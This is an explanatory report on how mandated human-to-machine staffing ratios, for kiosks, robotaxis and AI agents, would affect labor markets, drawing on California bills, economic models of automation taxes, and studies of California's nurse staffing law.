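# What mandated human-to-machine ratios would do to labor markets and AI deployment

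## What a human-to-machine ratio is and which laws already set one

A human-to-machine ratio is a rule that a firm must employ at least one person for every set number of machines it runs. For example, a ratio of 1:3 for self-checkout kiosks means a shop with six kiosks open needs two employees to attend them. A few governments have set such ratios for self-checkout and driverless taxis, which raises the question of what a ratio for AI agents would do. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software or other tools to carry out a multi-step task, such as processing a refund or fixing a bug in a program. A person gives it the task but does not direct each step.

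Supporters say ratios protect jobs and keep machines properly supervised. A ratio can do either only if it is binding, meaning that it requires more people than the firm would otherwise employ. A 1:3 rule has no effect on a shop that already has one attendant for every two kiosks. The rule may start to bind later, if better kiosks would let the shop manage with one attendant for every ten.

### Person, machine, period and penalty

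An inspector could not enforce a rule that said only "one person for every five machines." The rule must also specify who counts as the person, what counts as a machine, over what period the firm must meet the ratio, and what the firm pays if it falls short. SB 1246, a 2026 California bill on driverless vehicles, shows how much each of these details matters. The May 18 version, which the Assembly Committee on Transportation analyzed in *SB 1246* (2026), required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every five driverless passenger vehicles.

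A remote assistant is a person at a distance who advises or checks an automated vehicle when it asks for help, while a remote driver brakes and steers in real time. The bill counted both if they worked inside the United States and held a California driver's license. Without such conditions, a firm can meet a headcount rule cheaply by hiring less qualified or less experienced people (skill dilution) or by moving the jobs to a country where labor costs less (offshoring). The committee objected to the license requirement because only California residents can get a California license, so the bill would have shut other Americans out of the work, and because remote assistants do not drive.

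Deciding what counts as a machine is difficult, even for cars. The Assembly Committee on Transportation reported that Waymo, a robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, but it could not establish how many of those vehicles were on the road at once. If all of them were, Waymo's ratio was about 1:43, and a 1:5 rule would have required 600 people on duty. If only 1,000 were, the rule would have required 200. Waymo would have needed more staff in either case, but the requirement is three times as large if the whole fleet counts. Definitions also allow relabeling, which means changing what a worker, machine or task is called, or how it is grouped, so that the rule counts it differently. AI agents are easier to relabel than cars because they have no equivalent of a license plate, and a firm can split one agent into several or merge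 several into one.

SB 1246 required the ratio "at all times", which is about the strictest period a rule can set. A monthly average would have let a company have too few staff on Saturday night and make up the difference on Tuesday morning. That may be acceptable if the rule is meant to keep people in paid work, since the total hours are the same, but not if it is meant to ensure someone is available when many vehicles stall together.

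The penalty for missing the ratio was $5,000, which the committee called overly burdensome for a new industry. How burdensome the fine would be depends on how often a city could impose it. If all 3,000 Waymo vehicles were running, the company would have needed 530 more people on duty, who would cost more than $5,000 an hour at any wage above $10 an hour. A monthly fine would be far cheaper than complying. A fine for every hour of shortfall would be closer to the wage bill but still below it.

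### Staffing floors, supervision caps and machine ratios

Discussions of ratios often conflate three designs. A staffing floor sets a minimum number of workers for a given amount of work, such as one nurse for every five patients. A supervision cap limits how many junior workers or machines one qualified person may oversee, as when a state limits how many pharmacy technicians a pharmacist may supervise. A machine ratio ties the number of workers to the amount of equipment that can replace them.

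In practice, these designs differ in how easily the firm can change the other side of the ratio. A hospital can reduce its patient numbers only by closing beds or sending patients elsewhere, which loses revenue and may endanger people, so a binding staffing floor mainly pushes the hospital to hire. A pharmacy under a supervision cap has more flexibility, because it can either hire another pharmacist or use fewer technicians and have the pharmacist count pills. A shop under a machine ratio has the most, because it can comply by switching off a kiosk without hiring anyone. Whether that creates a job depends on whether the shop then opens a staffed checkout lane or lets the line grow.

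A machine ratio also differs from a nurse-to-patient ratio because machines, unlike patients, can replace some of the workers the rule requires. A kiosk, for example, can do a good part of a cashier's job. Hospitals have reasons to economize on nurses too, but a machine ratio makes a firm employ people alongside equipment it bought in order to employ fewer of them. The firm therefore has a standing reason to look for a way around the rule.

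Staffing floors and supervision caps are older than machine ratios, and researchers have studied them far more. Much of that research uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in a group affected by a rule with the change in a group that was not. If nurse employment grew by 5% in a state with a new floor and by 2% in similar states without one, the estimated effect of the floor would be three percentage points, assuming that employment would otherwise have grown at the same rate in all of them. Such results can inform predictions about AI agents, but they need some adjustment because a firm can reduce its number of agents much more easily than a hospital can reduce its number of patients.

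### Jobs and oversight

Unions are the most open about aiming to protect jobs. In Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025), Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said the federation had tried to limit stores' use of self-checkout to protect retail cashiers, and that much of its work went into preventing this kind of displacement.

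Oversight is more naturally the aim of safety regulators and emergency services. On December 20, 2025, a blackout in San Francisco caused Waymo vehicles to stop for two minutes or more 1,593 times. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, dispatchers called the company 31 times to have vehicles moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Senator Cortese's office, in *No Driver, No Oversight?*, presented SB 1246 as a way to stop companies from having one person monitor dozens of vehicles. The California DMV, the state's safety regulator, addressed the same problem by setting a response time instead. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced that companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. The rules leave staffing levels to the companies.

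Supporters of a mandated ratio often want both safe oversight and job protection. The service workers' union SEIU sponsored SB 1246 and argued for it in writing almost entirely on safety grounds, but the committee noted that the union also wanted the new remote jobs kept in the United States because the vehicles were replacing American drivers. Both concerns can be sincere, since a bus driver can reasonably care about safety and jobs. But they call for different ratios as the technology improves. If vehicles come to need help half as often, someone concerned only with oversight can let each assistant cover twice as many, while someone concerned with jobs has reason to keep the ratio unchanged, and more reason the less the assistants have to do.

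Employers dispute both the jobs and the oversight arguments for ratios. Niloy Ray, a lawyer who advises employers on AI, told Bloomberg Government that bans on automating particular work ignore the history of innovation. Cars put New York's carriage drivers out of business, he said, but created the job of taxi driver. That is a fair point about long-run employment, but it is little guide to what happened to the carriage drivers. On oversight, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association asked the legislature to keep staffing ratios out of statute and wait to see how the 30-second rule worked. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, listed an earlier 1:3 version of the ratio among the mandates in the bill that it considered arbitrary and prescriptive.

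The industry association has the stronger argument if a regulator can measure good supervision directly. The law can require quick responses if the public needs them, and a company that manages this with fewer people has done nothing wrong. But an inspector can count staff on any day, while only an emergency like the San Francisco blackout really tests a response-time rule, and by then a fire engine may already be stuck behind a stalled car.

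### The law in late 2026

Human-to-machine ratios are still rare. Long Beach, California, and the state of Rhode Island have set them for self-checkout, and China has a 1:3 rule for remotely supervised vehicles. California nearly set one for vehicles too. The version of SB 1246 described in the California Legislature's Senate analysis, *SB 1246*, required 1:3, and the May 18 version relaxed this to 1:5. In June the Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended striking the ratio. It accepted that research supported a figure of about five vehicles per person, but it noted that the same research found higher numbers still safe, and it thought it unreasonable to lock in a figure based on the vehicles of 2026. The ratio was gone by July 1, when the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance took up the bill in *SB 1246* (2026), although the bill still defined the vehicles the ratio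 would have counted.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026. The final text, which the legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 1246* (2026), requires a manufacturer to ensure "through its staffing and assignments" that remote drivers or assistants can respond immediately to every call or incident that needs them, except during telecommunications failures outside the company's control. The company can choose how many people it uses to meet that duty. The duty takes effect on July 1, 2028, and the main sanction is that the state will not renew or expand a permit unless the manufacturer certifies compliance. Legislators also narrowed the location rule before the bill passed. Remote drivers must work in the United States, but the operative sections don't require this of remote assistants, who do most of the work that a ratio would have covered.

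Most laws on AI at work instead require a human to be present, to review or to decide, without specifying how many. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) sorts the American versions of these human-in-the-loop laws into four groups, and none of the provisions it describes sets a number of people. The weakest require only simple review, such as a Virginia law that bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without human involvement. Stronger bills put the worker in command, with a right to override the system. Others give more weight to the worker's own evaluation, and the rest reserve particular tasks for people, as in an Illinois bill that prohibits AI from performing nursing assessments and triage, among other tasks. Khan also reports that some researchers regard the approach as "procedural theater", since even a cursory glance can satisfy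 the weaker versions.

California's SB 947, which Newsom also signed on September 30, bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone, starting July 1, 2027. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said the goal was to keep AI a tool under human control, in a statement Kobie quoted in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026). According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct "a human" to corroborate the decision, and must drop the system's output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it wrong. The employer must also tell the worker in writing what happened. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

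The text does not limit how many decisions one reviewer may handle in a day or set a minimum time for each, so a company with 50,000 employees could send every case to the same person in human resources. The enacted law also requires less of reviewers than the version Khan described in August. That version made them gather their own evidence about the worker, while the enacted law lets them use the same data that went into the system's output. The requirement still has some force, because in a dispute the employer has to show that it complied. And because the duty applies to each decision, nobody needs to count the machines, as they would under a ratio.

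California passed several other laws in September 2026 that also protect human roles without setting a number. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, lists one that keeps licensed health workers as the decision makers in clinical settings, one that stops administrators from replacing California State University faculty with AI, and one that requires public school employees and contractors to be human. Merchant credits the state's unions with winning them. A rule that teachers must be human protects the occupation but does not set how many teachers a school district must hire.

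San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, is considering an ordinance that would place obligations on businesses that replace workers with robots, without setting how many workers they must employ. Its supervisors voted 4-0 in September 2026 to advance a permit system for autonomous robots that would apply only in the county's unincorporated areas, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). The ordinance covers robots that run on lithium-ion batteries, use cameras or sensors, and operate with some autonomy in spaces open to workers or the public. For each worker whose job a robot takes, a business would have to offer another job at equal or better pay, give 60 days' notice with severance, or pay a fee into a county retraining fund, according to TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs*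 (2026). Final adoption was still pending in mid-September.

Palo Alto Daily Post's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026) reported that the sponsor, Supervisor Ray Mueller, was concerned that robots could interfere with evacuations and take service jobs, which are the two usual reasons. But a business that has paid for the workers it displaced could then run any number of robots with nobody beside them. A restaurant that opened with robots would have displaced no one, so it would seem to owe nothing under this part of the ordinance.

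No known law or bill, in California or elsewhere, sets how many AI agents a firm may run per person, though state legislatures have introduced so many AI bills since 2025 that an obscure one may do so. The closest existing models are the ratios for kiosks and robotaxis, which are easy to see, unlike AI agents.

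## What economic theory predicts

No government is known to have tried a ratio on AI agents, so a forecast of its effects has to start from theory. A useful model needs only three numbers. An agent costs c dollars an hour to run, a supervisor earns w dollars an hour, and the rule lets each supervisor oversee at most k agents. Each agent-hour then takes up 1/k of a supervisor's hour, so its full cost is

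p = c + w/k

A binding ratio therefore works like a tax of w/k on every hour an agent runs, except that the money goes to supervisors instead of the government. If the firm would have hired some supervisors anyway, only the added cost acts as a tax.

Suppose an agent costs $2 an hour, a supervisor earns $40 an hour, and firms would have one person oversee 40 agents without a mandate. Supervision then adds $1 to each agent-hour, for a full cost of $3. A 1:5 rule raises the supervision cost to $8 and the full cost to $10, which is equivalent to a tax of $7 per agent-hour. The change is about as large as the one SB 1246 would have forced on Waymo if its whole fleet was on the road.

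### How many supervisors a tighter ratio creates

If firms ran the same number of agents at any cost, cutting k from 40 to 5 would multiply supervisor jobs by eight. In practice they will run fewer agents as the cost rises. The number of supervisor jobs is

L = D(p)/k

where D(p) is the number of agent-hours firms want at cost p. The result depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which firms cut their agent-hours when the cost rises by 1%. It also depends on supervision's share of the full cost, s, which is w/k divided by p.

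Tightening the ratio by 1% means each agent needs 1% more supervision. This raises the full cost of an agent-hour by s percent, where s is supervision's share of that cost. Firms respond by cutting agent-hours by εs percent, where ε is the elasticity of their demand for agent-hours. The number of supervisor jobs therefore changes by about 1 − εs percent, so it rises only if εs is below 1. This is always the case if ε is 1 or less, because s is below 1. If ε is higher, tightening the ratio may add jobs at first and then eliminate them, because supervision's share of the cost grows as the ratio tightens.

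The table starts from 1,000 agents with 25 supervisors and assumes that ε is the same at every price.

| Ratio | Cost of an agent-hour | Supervisors if ε = 0.5 | Supervisors if ε = 1 | Supervisors if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:40 | $3 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1:20 | $4 | 43 | 38 | 28 |
| 1:10 | $6 | 71 | 50 | 25 |
| 1:5 | $10 | 110 | 60 | 18 |

With an elasticity of 2, supervisor jobs peak at 28 under a 1:20 rule, and a 1:5 rule leaves fewer supervisors than having no rule. With an elasticity of 1, firms spend $3,000 an hour whatever the ratio, but under the 1:5 rule $2,400 of that goes to supervisors, up from $1,000 without a rule. The economy gains 35 supervisors but loses the work of 700 of its 1,000 agents.

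The elasticity depends on how easily a firm can do without what the rule counts, so it is probably close to zero for a hospital's patients and much higher for a shop's kiosks. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates short-run price elasticities for language models at just above one.

That seems to point to the middle column for ε, but the elasticity for supervised agents may well be higher. The model's price is only part of the cost of an agent-hour, so a 1% rise in that price raises the full cost by less than 1%. If firms respond to the model's price with an elasticity of 1.1, and the model accounts for $2 of the $3, then the elasticity with respect to the full cost is about 1.65. A 1:5 rule would then leave about 27 supervisors, hardly more than the original 25. The elasticity may also be higher over several years than in the short run, because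 firms have more time to adjust.

### When the rule saves hand work

Supporters who want to protect jobs usually mean the jobs people already have, such as processing refunds by hand. A firm has reason to keep people in those jobs only if they cost no more than supervised agents. Let a be the share of a person-hour's work that an agent does in an hour, so that at a = 0.5 two agent-hours replace one person-hour. Getting a person-hour's worth of work from agents costs p/a, and hand work is competitive if w is no higher than that. Substituting c + w/k for p and solving for k gives

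k ≤ w/(aw − c)

At the same prices as before, the firm would go back to hand work only if the law allowed fewer than 1.05 agents per supervisor when a = 1, or fewer than 2.2 when a = 0.5. A 1:5 rule is much looser than either limit. If a = 0.5, it raises the cost of a person-hour's worth of agent work from $6 to $20, which is still only half a person's hourly wage.

This calculation assumes that supervisors and hand workers earn the same wage. If supervisors earn v instead, the limit becomes v/(aw − c). If the firm meets the rule with less qualified supervisors at $20 an hour, the limit at a = 0.5 falls from 2.2 agents per supervisor to 1.1, so the law would have to be twice as strict to protect the same hand workers. If the law required a qualification that raised supervisors' pay to $80 an hour, the limit would rise to 4.4.

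The wages of hand workers may also fall. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy in which robots and routine workers can do the same tasks. As long as firms use both, competition drives the routine wage to the cost of a robot, including tax, so a robot tax raises that wage directly. By the same logic, hand workers competing with agents at a = 0.5 could earn $6 an hour without the rule and $20 with a 1:5 rule, if supervisors still earned $40. The rule would then raise hand workers' pay, even though it is too weak to protect their jobs at $40.

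The calculation also assumes that agents and people are perfect substitutes, so the firm gives all the work to whichever is cheaper. In reality, agents are good at some tasks and bad at others. A firm will use them for tasks where a is above p/w, which is 0.075 at a cost of $3 and 0.25 at a cost of $10. The 1:5 rule therefore keeps people on the tasks in between, where an agent does 7.5% to 25% of a person's work in an hour, so even a moderate ratio can preserve some human work. But some workers use agents to get more done, and a rule that makes agents expensive reduces demand for those workers.

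A fixed ratio also requires less supervision for the same work as each agent does more. Under a 1:5 rule with a = 0.5, replacing 100 hours of human work takes 200 agent-hours and 40 supervisor-hours. If agents improve until a = 5, it takes 20 agent-hours and 4 supervisor-hours. The supervision cost of replacing an hour of human work falls from $16 to $1.60 under the same law. To keep the original 40 supervisor-hours, the legislature would have to require two supervisors for every agent. A staffing floor tied to the amount of work, such as one person for every 500 refunds, would not weaken as agents improve.

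### Comparing a ratio with a tax on automation

A government that wants to slow automation could tax it instead of mandating a ratio. Suppose it charged $7 per agent-hour and let firms choose their own staffing. An agent-hour would again cost $10, and with an elasticity of 1 firms would again run 300 agents. They would employ only 7.5 supervisors, but the government would collect $2,100 an hour, enough to pay another 52.5 people $40 an hour and bring the total to the same 60 as under the ratio. The government could also spend the money on retraining or give it to the workers who lost their jobs, whereas under a ratio firms must spend it all on supervising agents. Unless the extra supervision is useful in itself, the tax can do at least as well.

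Taxes also have practical advantages. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that firms already know how to pay taxes and governments know how to audit them. But they also note that AI activity is hard to define and measure, and that firms may move it to another jurisdiction. A ratio faces the same difficulties, since an inspector has to count agents to enforce it.

Under a mandated ratio, the money companies must spend goes directly to supervisors. New York state senator Hinchey first proposed taxing companies that replaced workers with AI, but removed the tax from the bill after failing to settle where the revenue would go, according to the National Law Review. A ratio is politically simpler than a tax in this respect, but the supervisors may not be the people who lost their jobs.

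Most economists who have calculated the best tax on automation put it below 10%. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, in a 2020 revision of their paper, found an optimal robot tax of 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after. The tax helps workers in routine jobs who are too far into their careers to change occupation, and it should be zero once they retire. Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2019), used evidence on how robots affected American wages to estimate an optimal tax of 1% to 3.7%. They also showed that the best tax can fall as machines get cheaper, even while inequality rises. Werning said in MIT's *Should we tax robots?* that they had "all the potential ingredients for this to be a big tax" and still found a small one.

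These models justify a tax because it reduces inequality, even though it also reduces output somewhat. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that slowing automation can be efficient even if the government does not care about inequality. Displaced workers need time to find new work and often can't borrow against their future pay, so they cut their spending sharply. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. In their model of the American economy, the best tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to about zero by year 25. It lengthens the half-life of the transition from 16 years to 22. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19%, and overall welfare rises by 0.20%.

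This is a good argument for slower displacement, but it supports only a mild ratio. A 7% tax on a $3 agent-hour is 21 cents, which is what firms would pay if a law tightened the ratio from 1:40 to about 1:33. The 1:5 rule is equivalent to a tax of more than 230%. AI agents may displace people much faster than the technologies in these models did, which would probably justify a tax above 7%, but the 1:5 rule's equivalent is more than 30 times that rate.

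Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give a reason for a much larger tax. Laid-off workers are also customers. A firm that automates keeps all the wages it saves but bears only part of the lost sales, because its rivals lose customers too. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for all of them together, even if every manager can see what is happening. In their model, a tax on each automated task corrects this, but a capital income tax or a universal basic income does not, because neither changes what a firm saves by automating one more task. A ratio on agents, like the task tax, reduces that saving.

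The paper's example could even justify the 1:5 rule. In it, workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of their lost wages through new jobs or transfers. Each displaced hour of work at $40 then costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × $40, or $14 in sales, and if there are many firms, rivals lose nearly all of it. If two agent-hours replace one person-hour, the right tax is $7 per agent-hour, the same amount the 1:5 rule adds. But these values are illustrative, not estimated, and the basic model assumes that the firms' owners spend nothing on the industry's products. This argument for a strict ratio depends on how much spending disappears, which nobody yet knows for AI agents.

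The models also differ on timing. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that a government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual ones, which may happen only once AI can replace them across many tasks. Rebelo and colleagues, like Beraja and Zorzi, would instead tax early and then phase the tax out. The effect of a fixed ratio fades as agents improve, a little like a phase-out. But it fades as fast as the technology improves, so the ratio would protect displaced workers least when agents improved fastest.

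### Make-work rules

Unions have won rules like this before. Economists call rules that make employers pay for unneeded labor make-work rules, or featherbedding, and theories of them date back to at least Weinstein's *Featherbedding* (1960). In a well-known example, union contracts kept a fireman on each diesel engine, in effect a 1:1 ratio, although diesels had no fire to tend as steam engines did. When Pacific ports began pouring grain into ships instead of loading it in bags, work rules required a gang of longshoremen to watch the grain being poured.

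*Competition, work rules and productivity* (Bridgman 2015) explains why workers might want a rule requiring idle hours instead of higher pay. A higher wage makes each additional hour of labor more expensive, so the firm hires fewer people. Making the firm pay for a fixed number of idle hours takes some of its profit without making additional hours more expensive. In the model, a union facing a monopoly can use such a rule to keep all its members employed at a higher wage. For example, if the price elasticity of demand is 4, the formulas imply that a quarter of all paid hours produce nothing and that wages are about 7% higher than without the rule.

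A union that wanted a share of the profits from automation would do better to bargain for a fixed crew or a cash payment than for a ratio of humans to agents. Under a ratio, the firm must pay for more supervision as it adds agents, which gives it a reason to run fewer of them.

Make-work rules also depend on weak competition. Bridgman describes how iron ore mines in Minnesota once divided maintenance work into nearly 30 job categories and had to employ at least one person in each. After cheap Brazilian ore entered the market, the number of categories fell below 10. A state law would bind every firm in the state, so local rivals could not undercut each other by ignoring it. But agents can do much of their work from anywhere, and a firm that competes with companies outside the state would face the same kind of outside competition as the mines did.

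Bridgman's model also suggests an argument for such rules. New technology lets a firm produce the same output with fewer people, and a union that fears for its members' jobs may accept it only in exchange for more work rules. Banning new rules could therefore slow its adoption. Workers might similarly accept agents only in exchange for a ratio, although this applies only where a union is strong enough to block them.

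### Oversight that firms have no reason to buy

The argument for a ratio is stronger if supervision prevents harm to people outside the firm. A firm that uses agents to screen tenants, for example, loses little when an agent wrongly rejects someone, so it may hire too few people to check the agents' decisions. In the running example, a 1:5 rule costs an extra $7 per agent-hour. Suppose an agent causes $10,000 of harm to outsiders once every 1,000 hours, or $10 an hour on average. The rule is then worth its cost for the agents that keep running if closer supervision prevents at least 70% of the harm. If the same harm happens only once every 10,000 hours, it averages $1 an hour, and even preventing all of it would not justify the extra $7.

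A regulator could address this harm by setting a price, such as a tax on unsupervised agents, or a quantity, such as a ratio. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when each is better. With perfect information they give the same result. If the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost, the advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

where σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost of one more unit, and B″ and C″ measure how sharply the benefit and cost curves bend. B″ is negative, so a quantity rule is better only if benefits bend more sharply than costs. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, credited Weitzman, among others, with persuading economists that either instrument could be superior.

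The formula favors a price for protecting jobs, because the sixtieth job a rule saves is worth about as much as the fifty-ninth. It may favor a fixed limit for oversight, where harm may rise sharply past a certain point. If a person can follow five agents but starts to miss alarms at six, slightly exceeding the limit does a lot of harm, so a fixed limit is safer than a tax that some firms would choose to pay. Weitzman also noted that a quantity rule has an advantage if a regulator can easily check whether a firm complies but can't easily measure the harm itself. That favors a ratio, since an inspector can easily count supervisors.

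Weitzman's analysis also provides a reason not to set a single ratio for all agents. Prices do better when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because each can adjust to its own costs. An agent that sorts email needs far less supervision than one that changes a hospital's drug orders, so a 1:5 rule would be wasteful for the first and might be too lax for the second. A ratio makes more sense for a narrow class of dangerous uses where the limit on human attention is known.

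Even there, a ratio guarantees only that people are present. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that effective oversight is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and interact with one another. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI wears down the skills that oversight requires, so supervisors may get worse at the job over time. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by Bastani and Cachon showing that as AI becomes more reliable, giving people an incentive to check it properly becomes prohibitively expensive. A supervisor who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking, and the firm complies with the ratio whether or not the supervisor looks.

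## Nurse staffing mandates: evidence from before-and-after studies

Hospitals provide the best evidence on how employers respond when a law sets minimum staffing levels. Most of it comes from California, whose legislature passed AB 394 in 1999 after years of campaigning by the California Nurses Association, the state's main nurses' union. The state health department set the ratios, which took effect in January 2004. Hospitals had to have at least one nurse for every six patients on general medical and surgical wards, and one for every five from 2005.

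California suits before-and-after studies unusually well. Its hospitals report nursing hours to the state separately for each unit, so researchers can follow the same wards for more than a decade on either side of the rule. Researchers can compare hospitals that fell well short of the ratio with those that already met it, and with hospitals in other states. Hospitals also had little reason to hire early, because the department published draft ratios in January 2002 but did not announce the final ones until July 2003.

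The state set no specific fines for violating the ratio until 2020, when it began fining hospitals $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one. Hospitals mostly complied anyway. Raja (2023), in *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*, found that only 7 of 212 hospitals averaged fewer than one nurse per five patients in 2006. More than seven probably broke the rule at some point, since it applied at every hour and an annual average hides understaffed shifts. Raja suggests that hospitals complied because they feared bad publicity, since unions encouraged nurses to report violations and the state issued citations.

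South Korea also has a legal minimum, but only 63% of its larger hospitals met it in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*. One possible reason for the difference is that people on California's wards knew the ratio and wanted it kept. About 44% of the state's hospital nurses belonged to a union.

### How hospitals met the ratio

Raja compared 150 hospitals whose medical and surgical wards averaged fewer than one nurse per four patients in 2000–2002 with 62 better-staffed hospitals. She drew the line at 1:4 because a hospital that averaged slightly better than 1:5 over a year would still have fallen below 1:5 on some shifts. A line at 1:5 gave similar results. After she adjusted for how sick patients were, staffing in the two groups had moved in parallel before the state announced the final ratios, which supports using the better-staffed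 hospitals as a comparison group.

The table shows how the understaffed hospitals changed relative to the others. The heart-attack results run to 2008 and the rest to 2010.

| Outcome | Change at understaffed hospitals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing time per patient day | +58 minutes (21%) | Yes |
| Wage bill per patient day | +9% | Yes |
| Total cost per patient day | +7% | No |
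| Available beds | −16 (14%) | Yes |
| Patient days | −7% | No |
| Hourly wage of registered nurses | −3.3% | Yes |
| Length of stay after a heart attack | −5% | Yes |
| Readmissions within 30 days | −2% | No |
| Deaths in hospital after a heart attack | −4% | No |

The 58-minute increase is adjusted for how sick the patients were. Without that adjustment, the increase is 36 minutes, which is still a large change in a patient's day.

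Hospitals that started with fewer than about one nurse per 5.3 patients increased nursing time by 19%, more than hospitals that started closer to the required ratio. Raja ran the same comparison on intensive care units as a placebo test. State law had required one nurse for every two intensive care patients since the 1970s, and 197 of the 205 hospitals with such a unit already exceeded that standard, so AB 394 should have had no effect there. Another shock to the understaffed hospitals, such as a change in what insurers paid, would probably have affected intensive care too, but Raja found no significant change there in nearly all the outcomes she tested.

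The understaffed hospitals had been filling only 56% of their beds, and they seem to have cut some of the spare ones because a stricter ratio makes each more expensive to keep ready. The ratio applies only to occupied beds, but hospitals also schedule nurses for some patients they might admit overnight. Raja could not tell whether any of these hospitals then had to turn patients away.

Raja's evidence on beds is weaker than her evidence on staffing. Hospitals just below the required staffing level cut about as many beds as hospitals far below it, even though the rule cost them less. The effect on patient numbers is also uncertain. If the estimates of a 7% rise in cost and a 7% fall in patient days are right, hospitals reduced care in response to higher costs about as readily as firms reduce their use of language models when prices rise. But neither estimate is statistically significant, and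 Raja doubts that the mandate caused the continuing decline in patient days after 2010.

California's nurse staffing ratios clearly cost hospitals money, but it is less clear that they put many hospitals in financial trouble. Reiter, Harless and colleagues, in *Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation and the Financial Performance of California Hospitals*, compared 203 California hospitals with 407 in 12 states without such a law. They divided the hospitals into quarters by their staffing before the rule. Expenses rose significantly in all but the best-staffed quarter, while operating margins fell significantly only in the two middle quarters. Reiter and colleagues had expected the worst-staffed hospitals to suffer most. Healthforce Center at UCSF's *Assessing the Impact of California's Nurse Staffing Ratios on Hospitals*, which combined statistics with interviews at 12 hospitals, however, found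 no relationship between the ratios and the general decline in margins after 2004.

### Whether the mandate created nursing jobs

A state's hospitals can raise the ratio of nurses to patients without hiring more nurses, either by treating fewer patients or by reclassifying existing staff. Munnich (2013), in *The labor market effects of California's minimum nurse staffing law*, found that ratios on medical and surgical wards rose substantially after the mandate. But in two national surveys, Munnich found no effect on the total number of registered nurses in California hospitals or on the hours they worked. Munnich's explanation is that some hospitals closed and others reclassified staff.

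According to Raja, Munnich found evidence that hospitals moved registered nurses from management roles into clinical ones. This helps the ward if those nurses take on patients, but if only their job titles change, the hospital complies without hiring anyone or changing the care patients receive.

Raja's figures suggest a rough limit on how much relabeling took place within the ward. Nursing time per patient day rose by 58 minutes, but time from all ward staff except physicians rose by only 52. Other staff's time therefore fell by about six minutes, probably in part because nurses took over work from aides. Relabeling could explain at most about a tenth of the increase in nursing time. This limit does not cover managers a hospital moved to the ward from a central office, because they would look like new staff.

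Hospital closures may have eliminated more jobs than relabeling hid. *California's Minimum Nurse-Staffing Law and its Impact on Hospital Closure* (2016), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, matched California hospitals with similar ones elsewhere. After the law passed, the California hospitals closed at 2.25 times the rate of the matched hospitals, and their emergency departments closed at 2.84 times the rate. California was also requiring hospitals to prepare for earthquakes in those years, as Reiter and colleagues note, and the cost of strengthening buildings could have closed some of them. But within California, the hospitals with the fewest nurses before the law were the most affected, which suggests that the ratios contributed.

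Raja's study cannot settle this because she included only hospitals that operated throughout the period, so her data exclude any nurse who lost a job when a hospital closed.

Other researchers did find employment growth. Harless (2019), in *Reassessing the labor market effects of California's minimum nurse staffing regulations*, used a larger survey of nurses than Munnich did and found that, after the rule, the number of employed registered nurses grew significantly faster in California than in other states. Chen, Gupta and Richards (2016), in *Legislating Labor Demand in the Hospital Sector*, concluded that higher pay drew nurses to the state.

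The ratios may not have caused all of this growth. California was short of nurses when it announced the ratios, with about 20% of positions vacant in 2000. The state responded to the shortage by expanding training, and it gained 26 nursing programs between 2000 and 2007, a 25% increase. Unless other states expanded training just as fast, comparing California with them counts the effect of those programs as an effect of the ratios.

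The effect on nurse employment was probably positive but small. Raja estimated that the mandate raised demand at her 150 understaffed hospitals by 476 full-time-equivalent registered nurses, or about three per hospital, but the underlying estimates are not statistically significant. Munnich's result is compatible with Raja's because a national survey could easily miss a change of this size, and a few closures could cancel it. In both studies, the ratio increased staffing per patient much more than nurse employment.

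A floor can also protect jobs later, when employers want to cut them. *The impact of California's staffing mandate and the economic recession* (Dierkes, Do and colleagues, 2022) compares hospital staffing in California and other states over 20 years. Registered nurse hours per patient changed at similar rates in both groups before the ratios, then grew faster in California. During the recession that began in 2008, they held steady in California but fell elsewhere. Many California hospitals had probably staffed above the legal minimum on an ordinary day, but when they were under pressure to save money, they could not cut below it. A study that covers only good years will therefore understate how many jobs a floor protects.

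### Pay and experience

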